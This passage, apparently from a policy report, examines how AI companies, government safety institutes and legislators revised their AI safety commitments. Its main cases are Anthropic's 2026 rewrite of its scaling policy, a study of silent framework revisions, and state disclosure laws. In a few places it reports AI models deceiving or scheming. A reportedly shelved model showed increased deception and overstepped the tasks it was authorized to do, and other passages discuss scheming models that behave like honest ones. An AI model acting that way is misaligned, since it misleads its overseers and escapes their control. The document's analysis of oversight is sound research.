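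The team had already published evidence against its earlier approach. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, from March 2025, evaluated a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to label. The researchers used it to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data, but a much simpler statistical method did better. Nanda and colleagues also gave a separate reason for the change. Current models already show some of the behavior that worries safety researchers, so researchers can study it directly.

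Leo Gao of OpenAI replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), defending the larger aim. Gao argued that an honest model and a scheming one may behave identically, in which case only understanding the mechanism can tell them apart. Gao also disputed that progress had stalled. Gao and colleagues had recently trained small models with most of their internal connections set to zero, and could trace the few that carried out a simple task, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code. Those models were far less capable than commercial ones, so it is uncertain whether the method will scale. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set a goal of developing interpretability that could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

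Google DeepMind's change is the clearest case of adaptation among these programs. The team announced it, published the negative results that had contributed to it, and chose new tasks that it could fail. Gao may still be right that the practical methods will miss a carefully deceptive model. Because the team said plainly what work it was giving up, other researchers could see that this work still needed to be done.

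A British program changed course at about the same time. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of high-risk research, had set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which aimed to use AI in critical systems such as power grids only when its output came with a mathematical proof that it met a safety specification. ARIA had intended to fund both specialized AI models and the mathematical tools for this work. In late 2025 it dropped the models and broadened the work on the tools because commercial AI was improving so quickly. This also looks like adaptation, since ARIA explained the change publicly and the progress of commercial models was a good reason for it whether or not the program was in trouble.

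### The renamed safety institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models, and renamed them in 2025. In February, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The original institute had also planned to study AI's wider effects on society.

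Kyle said that the government institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a list of subjects it would no longer focus on. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, objected to the removal of bias from the government institute's work. But the public could see what the government had removed, and the government institute kept its research on whether people could lose control of AI systems. In July 2025 it started an international fund for alignment research, initially worth £15 million. The British change was therefore an adaptation, though Kyle had no need to claim that the work would stay the same.

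Bengio and colleagues handled a similar change better. Their 2026 report covers less than the first edition, and Bengio says so in the foreword. In a note, they list what they left out, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They explain that they narrowed the report because a United Nations panel would cover the broader concerns.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said the old standards would no longer limit innovators. This was a weak reason, because the institute could not regulate anyone and tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Lutnick kept the testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. He also gave the center new tasks, including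 assessing foreign AI systems and opposing what the government considered burdensome regulation abroad.

That September, the center published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable than the best American models and much easier for an attacker to hijack. This is useful safety information, but it also served the center's new purpose of promoting American AI. The American case is undecided. Concern about foreign models is a reasonable ground for part of the change Lutnick announced, but the complaint about censorship does not justify the rest. A better test will be whether the center publishes equally critical findings about American models.

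## AI companies' safety commitments and how they were rewritten

OpenAI's pledge of computing power was for one research team. The leading AI companies have also published *frontier safety frameworks*, policies that state which dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had published their own by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI.

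Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. The largest revision, in February 2026, removed an implied promise to pause if the company could not make its models safe enough.

### The promise and its footnote

The original policy consisted of *if-then commitments*. Anthropic named capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and matched them to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model was about to reach a threshold and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to stop.

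In their summaries, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both describe a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 rewrite, had helped develop the idea with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that one aim was to create "forcing functions". If a company cannot train its next model without certain protections, its staff have an urgent reason to build them. This seems to have worked for a while. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic put the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, into effect in May 2025.

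Anthropic's promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund quote the 2023 version, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" racing toward imminent catastrophe. The second version made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. But the broader exception was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be unconditional.

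### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It also downgraded one threshold, for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help, to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that these abilities, at the level it originally considered, did not require such safeguards.

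Anthropic admitted at the same time that it had broken some of its own rules. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. It now dropped the fixed margin because nobody could predict capabilities that precisely. Anthropic narrowed its commitment after failing to meet it, but it recorded the failure, which missile defense officials seldom did.

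The change of 14 May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard already did not require it to stop highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders, and it put ASL-3 into effect the same month. It argued that the main danger at this level came from many users getting around the safeguards rather than a few employees stealing a model. That is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the month it had to meet it, which invites the suspicion that it could not have met the old one.

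### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares the main clauses, using Williams and Freund's account and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Clause | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) |
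|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause | Pause | Delay only in two cases that depend on rivals |
| If rivals are careless | May loosen limits in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Stronger future safeguards are no longer promised alone |
| Security against state hackers | Largely undefined | Promised for a later level, but never clearly defined | Recommended for the whole industry |
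| Automated AI research | No separate threshold | One threshold, then two | One threshold, reworded in April and July |
| Public reporting | Updates to the policy | Summaries of capability and safeguard reports | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Roadmap of goals |

Anthropic's old policy committed the company to adopt, at a later stage, protection meant to stop states from stealing a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior. This kind of protection corresponds to Level 4 of the five security levels that RAND, an American research institute, has defined for AI models. In the new policy, Level 4 appears only among the recommendations for the industry.

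Anthropic promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections or better, whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund therefore find that the rewrite weakened only future commitments. But Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks from its categories without giving a reason. They guess that the company no longer considers these risks likely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrow cases, both involving *highly capable* models, meaning those that pass the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match those competitors' precautions.

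Anthropic considers a case between these two likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The policy requires no delay in that case, so whether it binds Anthropic depends on the least careful serious competitor, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too.

### Anthropic's two reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field.

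The strength of this argument depends on how much a pause would affect the other developers. Suppose Anthropic adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and two rivals add three points each, for a total of about seven. If Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about six. Pausing increases the total risk only if the loss of a careful competitor raises each rival's share above 3.5 points. Anthropic has not published an estimate of this effect. A pause might instead reduce the rivals' share because, as Williams and Freund point out, it would be a credible sign of danger and could push governments to act.

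The second reason is that the old policy gave people at Anthropic a motive to read ambiguous test results as negative, because admitting that a model had reached a threshold would mean costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out.

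This second reason would be valid even if Anthropic had no trouble meeting its commitments. The first is more closely tied to the company's difficulties. Rivals existed in 2023, and Anthropic had already included an exit clause in case they were careless. The change since then was that the levels requiring stronger, more expensive safeguards were getting closer. Anthropic openly acknowledged that it might be impossible to achieve those safeguards alone, and cited RAND's finding that its fifth level of security was "currently not possible".

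### Was a promise broken?

Critics say that Anthropic made a promise, benefited from the trust it earned, and withdrew it when keeping it was about to require a sacrifice. The footnote is only a partial defense. Under the second version, Anthropic could use that exit only if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic did not claim that this had happened. The new policy said that the situation Anthropic feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Because Anthropic changed the rule instead of using the exit, it never had to show that any particular rival was careless.

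Anthropic's description of its old policy also supports the critics. The company now says it had committed to keeping risk acceptable "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. This leaves out the footnote and makes the promise sound stronger than it was. Williams and Freund find that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety, objects more to what replaced the promise. The policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and the company decides whether its own argument is strong. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that there are "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. This goes slightly too far, since the ASL-3 protections are a condition on releases that Anthropic could visibly break, but it fairly describes what the policy requires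 for more dangerous models.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They came to view it more favorably after comparing three options. Anthropic could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exit, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

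They still fault Anthropic for leaving out commitments within its power, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before it deploys very capable models. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

The case that Anthropic was honest about dropping its promise to pause would be stronger if the company had been more direct. Its announcement of version 3.0 gives a long and fairly candid account of what had gone wrong, but never uses the word "pause". Karnofsky was clearer, and called the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest change in the new version. Anthropic therefore acknowledged that it had narrowed its commitments, though less prominently than it had advertised the original promise.

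### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic worries that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that nobody has time to respond to new dangers. From March 2025, its safety policy had two thresholds for this risk. A model would pass the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Version 3.0 of the policy kept only the higher threshold.

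On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required Anthropic to argue that it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, so it had not simply avoided the work. But its general complaint that thresholds are ambiguous is a reason to write a clearer threshold rather than keep only the higher one, so the change to this clause looks like goal drift.

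The remaining threshold requires twice the normal rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, which gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

Anthropic revised the definition again on 8 July, so that AI doubling the rate of progress would not count if it only offset a slowdown. Suppose progress normally brings a ninefold gain a year, but without AI's help the gain would have fallen to threefold, which is half the rate because 3 × 3 = 9. If AI tools restore the ninefold gain, they have doubled the rate of progress, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating. That reason is coherent, but the change also makes the threshold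 harder to reach.

The timing mattered because Anthropic was close to the threshold. In its August report, the company said its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the unpublished figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

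On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The statement was in an amended prospectus for its sale of shares, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. Still, Anthropic made the declaration when it could have waited for proof. This is what we would expect if the old policy had discouraged such declarations. It also fits a less flattering explanation, that making the declaration now had few consequences for the company.

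Once the threshold is reached, the new policy requires Anthropic to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyze records of all critical development work, test its models for harmful tendencies, and report the results with outside review. The policy requires a pause only if one of the two cases involving rivals applies.

### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic offered the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap as partial replacements for what it had dropped. In a Risk Report, it must estimate the overall danger from its models, including some used only inside the company, and explain why the benefits justify that danger. If its case depends heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve. In July Anthropic reduced the number of people guaranteed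 to see the full report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200, to protect sensitive details as it grew.

The Roadmap is a list of dated goals that Anthropic calls public but not binding. The policy includes a rule against narrowing, which none of the missile defense programs had. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it could not achieve it.

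The results of the first eight months, which Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists by goal, were mixed. The company wanted an automated system that could match the outsiders it pays to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. Anthropic met this goal almost three months early, and the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. The company was less successful with a trial of extreme security measures. It moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September to free resources for other security work, then reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal without focusing on the physical controls that were part of it.

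The rule against convenient narrowing faced its hardest test in October. Anthropic had planned to check by 1 October that its training and models followed its published principles for Claude, and to test its own safety arguments thoroughly. It retired the goal on 19 October. It said a check of its training data had found nothing that existing reviews were missing, which is a good reason to stop that check. It also admitted that it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended, but gave no reason for that part beyond wanting to reconsider which goals were most effective. Readers can see this only because Anthropic keeps its old goals online next to the explanations.

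### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. This resembles Anthropic's old exit clause but has more conditions.

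Google DeepMind had gone further that February. In the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry a year later. The reaction to Anthropic's change was probably stronger because the company had seemed to promise more.

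OpenAI and Google DeepMind have differed in how they changed the risks they cover. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which it planned to handle through its usage rules and other policies. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research and replaced autonomy with a narrower category for AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

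The numbers in the thresholds for automated research differ widely, though the thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's highest level, "critical", can be reached when models improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep doing so for months. Anthropic's requires only a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI also has a lower level, which a model reaches when it helps each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Anthropic removed its lower level in 2026.

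All three companies decide for themselves whether they have met their standards. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists the bodies responsible: an internal advisory group at OpenAI that reports to its leadership and a board committee, internal councils at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's board and trust.

### A shelved model, a protest and a pause

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI held the model back without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which counts against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. But the decision delayed OpenAI by only weeks, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November,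 and it kept its position in the industry.

Anthropic's position that autumn was more awkward. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, but METR then found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as the year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

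On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, but the signers included people who want AI to develop faster, so the number does not measure how many people felt misled by the February rewrite. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, criticized the company over the same race, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

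Twelve days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued for slowing down and for laws that would limit the speed of self-improvement. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

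The pause is the best evidence that Anthropic did not drop its promise just to be free of restraint, but it restrains the company less than the old promise, which covered training as well as deployment. The threshold Anthropic had declared met that month is for models that speed up research inside the company, and pausing general release does not prevent that use. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic pause whenever it sees fit but sets no conditions for ending this kind of pause.

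### How far the likeness to missile defense goes

The closest similarity between the two cases is that in both, the old standard stayed in writing, but no one had to meet it by any date. When SDI's managers lowered the required performance in 1987, they kept Reagan's goal as the purpose of later phases that nobody had defined. Anthropic kept its demanding standards as recommendations for the industry and calls them its "north star".

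Weapons programs and AI companies have different motives for retreating from their original goals, however. A weapons program that narrows its goal protects its budget, because Congress is more willing to pay for something that looks achievable. A safety commitment brings in no budget and restrains the company that makes it, so the company gains freedom by weakening it. The company may also lose some trust, which matters to Anthropic because, as Amodei writes, many of its recruits chose it for its safety practices.

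This difference affects when we should expect changes. Missile defense goals tended to shrink when technology disappointed or funding was in danger. A company has the strongest reason to weaken a safety commitment when its technology is succeeding, just before the commitment becomes burdensome. Two of Anthropic's changes fit this pattern. It excluded insiders in the month ASL-3 took effect, and it removed the lower research threshold two weeks after saying that threshold was getting hard to rule out. Two cases are few, and Anthropic's explanations for them are not absurd. But an auditor who expects commitments to shrink after failures, as missile defense goals did, would look at the wrong time.

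AI companies' safety commitments are better compared with the limits the United States accepted on its own missile defenses, such as Paul Nitze's cost test and the ABM Treaty. The treaty also allowed withdrawal for "extraordinary events", and the United States withdrew in 2002 while Russia was still bound by the same limits. Anthropic had a better excuse for withdrawing its own commitments, because its rivals had never promised it anything. But the United States had to state its reasons and wait six months, while Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its safety policy on the day it took effect.

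## Detecting changed goals in AI: comparing versions, outside review and disclosure laws

Anthropic kept the old version of its safety policy online after replacing it in February 2026, so anyone could compare the two. GAO's auditors had similarly traced changes in SDI's mission by comparing official statements from different years. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) applied this method to the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, wanted to know how many of the changes each company mentioned in its own account of a revision.

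### Comparing versions commitment by commitment

Zhu first collected every available version of the frameworks, mostly from the companies' websites but some from the Internet Archive. Zhu could not find three known versions. Zhu also collected each company's account of each revision, which might be a list of changes, an announcement, or a *redline* (a copy with every edit marked). Seven companies had published more than one version, for a total of 19 revisions, and Zhu traced 12 of these in the main analysis.

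Zhu identified each commitment, meaning a statement that the company does or will do something, and looked for the matching passage in the next version. Zhu classed a change as *material* if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" was therefore material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force was not.

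Zhu then checked each material change against the company's account. Zhu classed a change as *announced* if someone who read only the account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was *partly announced* if the account named the commitment or its general topic but not the direction or substance of the change, and *silent* otherwise.

In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, one threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the model "has been used" to do so, and progress is accelerating "from historical rates". Zhu matched the two passages because both define the first threshold for the same risk, and classed the change as a weakening because version 3.0 dropped the 2x figure.

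That reason is debatable, because Zhu's own rules treat a phrase after "e.g." as an illustration that a company can usually drop without changing the rule. But two other edits support the verdict. The baseline no longer has dates, and the threshold no longer covers a model that could speed up research but hasn't yet been used to do so.

The last step was to read Google DeepMind's announcement, in which the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions. The announcement correctly identified the definitions as what had changed, but "sharpened" would lead a reader to expect a more precise definition. Zhu concluded that the change was a weakening and that the company had partly announced it.

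### What Zhu found

Companies published accounts of eight of the 12 revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64 percent) were silent or only partly announced. Zhu calls this percentage the strict rate. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was 30 percent (118 changes).

| Revision | Material changes | Silent or partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
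| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account | No account |

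Zhu left xAI out of both rates because the company had published no account to check for completeness. If its 88 changes count as silent, the strict rate rises to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. If a company covers three weakened commitments with one vague line, the coder counts three undisclosed changes, although a reader might see only one omission. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the framework, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

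Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the binding text. This figure overstates the companies' overall retreat because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, slightly less than half of all the changes were weakenings. The 75 percent also includes commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which Zhu classed as weakened.

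By the strict measure, companies failed to disclose 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Companies therefore mentioned the topic about equally often in both cases, but were less likely to make clear that a commitment had become weaker. Zhu does not conclude that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe what is new.

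A redline avoids most of this problem. Anthropic published one for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions separately and found five material changes, all marked. Without the redline, two of the five would have gone unannounced or been only partly announced. But a redline also marks trivial edits, and readers must still work out which changes matter and whether they weaken anything.

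Checking version numbers does not catch every change. In March 2025 Meta replaced the text of its framework but kept the label "version 1.1". The old text covered models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, while the new text covered only those that exceed them. Zhu could detect this because the Internet Archive had kept the earlier file.

### How far the raters agreed

Zhu wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's Claude helped with the first pass through 710 commitments. Zhu then had the model repeat the work three times and had two other Claude models code a sample of 50.

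The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two other models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's codes on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced it. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Most disagreements on the second question were between "announced" and "partly announced", and they had little effect on the total. The strict rate in the sample was 52 and 55 percent under the two models' codes, compared with 58 percent under Zhu's.

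The lenient rate is less reliable than the strict rate. It fell from 53 to 30 percent while Zhu was rechecking disputed cases, mainly because many silent changes were reclassified as partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The raters were all versions of one company's model, so they may share mistakes, and that company's policy accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. A few independent human coders would be a much better check.

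### Scoring each framework against a fixed list

Another way to detect a weaker commitment is to score every framework against the same criteria and see whether a revision lowers the score. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this for the same 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, a research organization that also helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework.

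The researchers drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a framework scored from zero if it did not mention it to 100 percent if it met it fully. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". The researchers then averaged the scores, weighting the criteria by importance. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more reviewed the results. The median company scored 18 percent, and Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent. A framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

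Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost points. xAI had promised to have outside experts test its safeguards, but dropped that commitment in its new version. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for changes like these and said that, without one, outsiders cannot easily tell a weaker commitment from a sensible adjustment.

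They also warn that a company may have strong safeguards that its framework does not describe, or may ignore the ones it promises. xAI, for example, had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An earlier draft of the framework had set capability thresholds, and in July 2025 Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published that August, no longer contained the thresholds. Comparing the versions can show that the thresholds disappeared, but someone had to test the model to learn that it had already exceeded some of them.

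### California's rule on changes

Legislators have since made publishing a framework a legal duty. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the first such state law in the United States, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to *large frontier developers*, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

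The law does not define a material modification (DLA Piper, 2025). Its publication rule also does not require a company to keep the old version online, which outsiders need to compare versions. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, according to Williams and Freund. The framework's changelog lists four versions, but Zhu found that the first three were no longer available. If Anthropic treats this document as its legal framework, a change to its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy may not trigger the California rule.

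Zhu's main objection is that a company's justification for a revision does not have to list what changed. A company could write a paragraph about simplifying its policy without mentioning the commitments it dropped. Zhu wants the law to require a list of every material change and its direction. In the three revisions completed before the law took effect, 60 percent of the changes were silent or partly announced, compared with 67 percent in the five completed afterward. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, but they give no sign that it helped.

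xAI published another revision on 30 June 2026. Zhu counted 44 material changes in it and found no account of any of them. Zhu does not say that xAI broke the law, and the missing definition would make that hard to establish.

A legal minimum can also lead companies to weaken their own commitments. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in 2026 it changed this to at least every 12 months. Its changelog described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

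### Who must report incidents, and the penalties

California also requires large developers to report to its Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These reports, which the public never sees, summarize any assessments the developers have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

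New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York may therefore be able to ask for more detail without a new law.

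Illinois followed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a law that copies California's 30-day rule on modifications and adds a yearly outside audit.

The European Union regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Zhu reports that signatories must assess their framework at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. These requirements go further than California's, but a company could still meet them with a changelog entry that names only a general topic. The AI Office will at least have every version, so its staff could do Zhu's comparison themselves.

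| Law | Start date | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | The state | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
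| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California and Illinois, a company that learns of an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable public authority within 24 hours.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1 million, or 0.01 percent of its revenue, for one violation in California, and up to $300 million in Europe. The European fine is for breaking the AI Act, not for departing from the voluntary Code.

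President Trump has tried to stop the states from regulating AI. On 11 December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not cancel any state law, because that takes a court or an act of Congress. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a House bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). All three state laws were still on the books in October, when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) appeared.

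### Auditors and employees

An outside auditor can check whether a company did what its framework requires, which comparing versions of the text cannot show. Anthropic has a third party review its compliance about once a year. Stelling and colleagues note that this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer might confirm that Anthropic wrote a required report without judging whether the report's conclusion was right. Among the 12 companies, G42 made the strongest promise of an external audit. None of them promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

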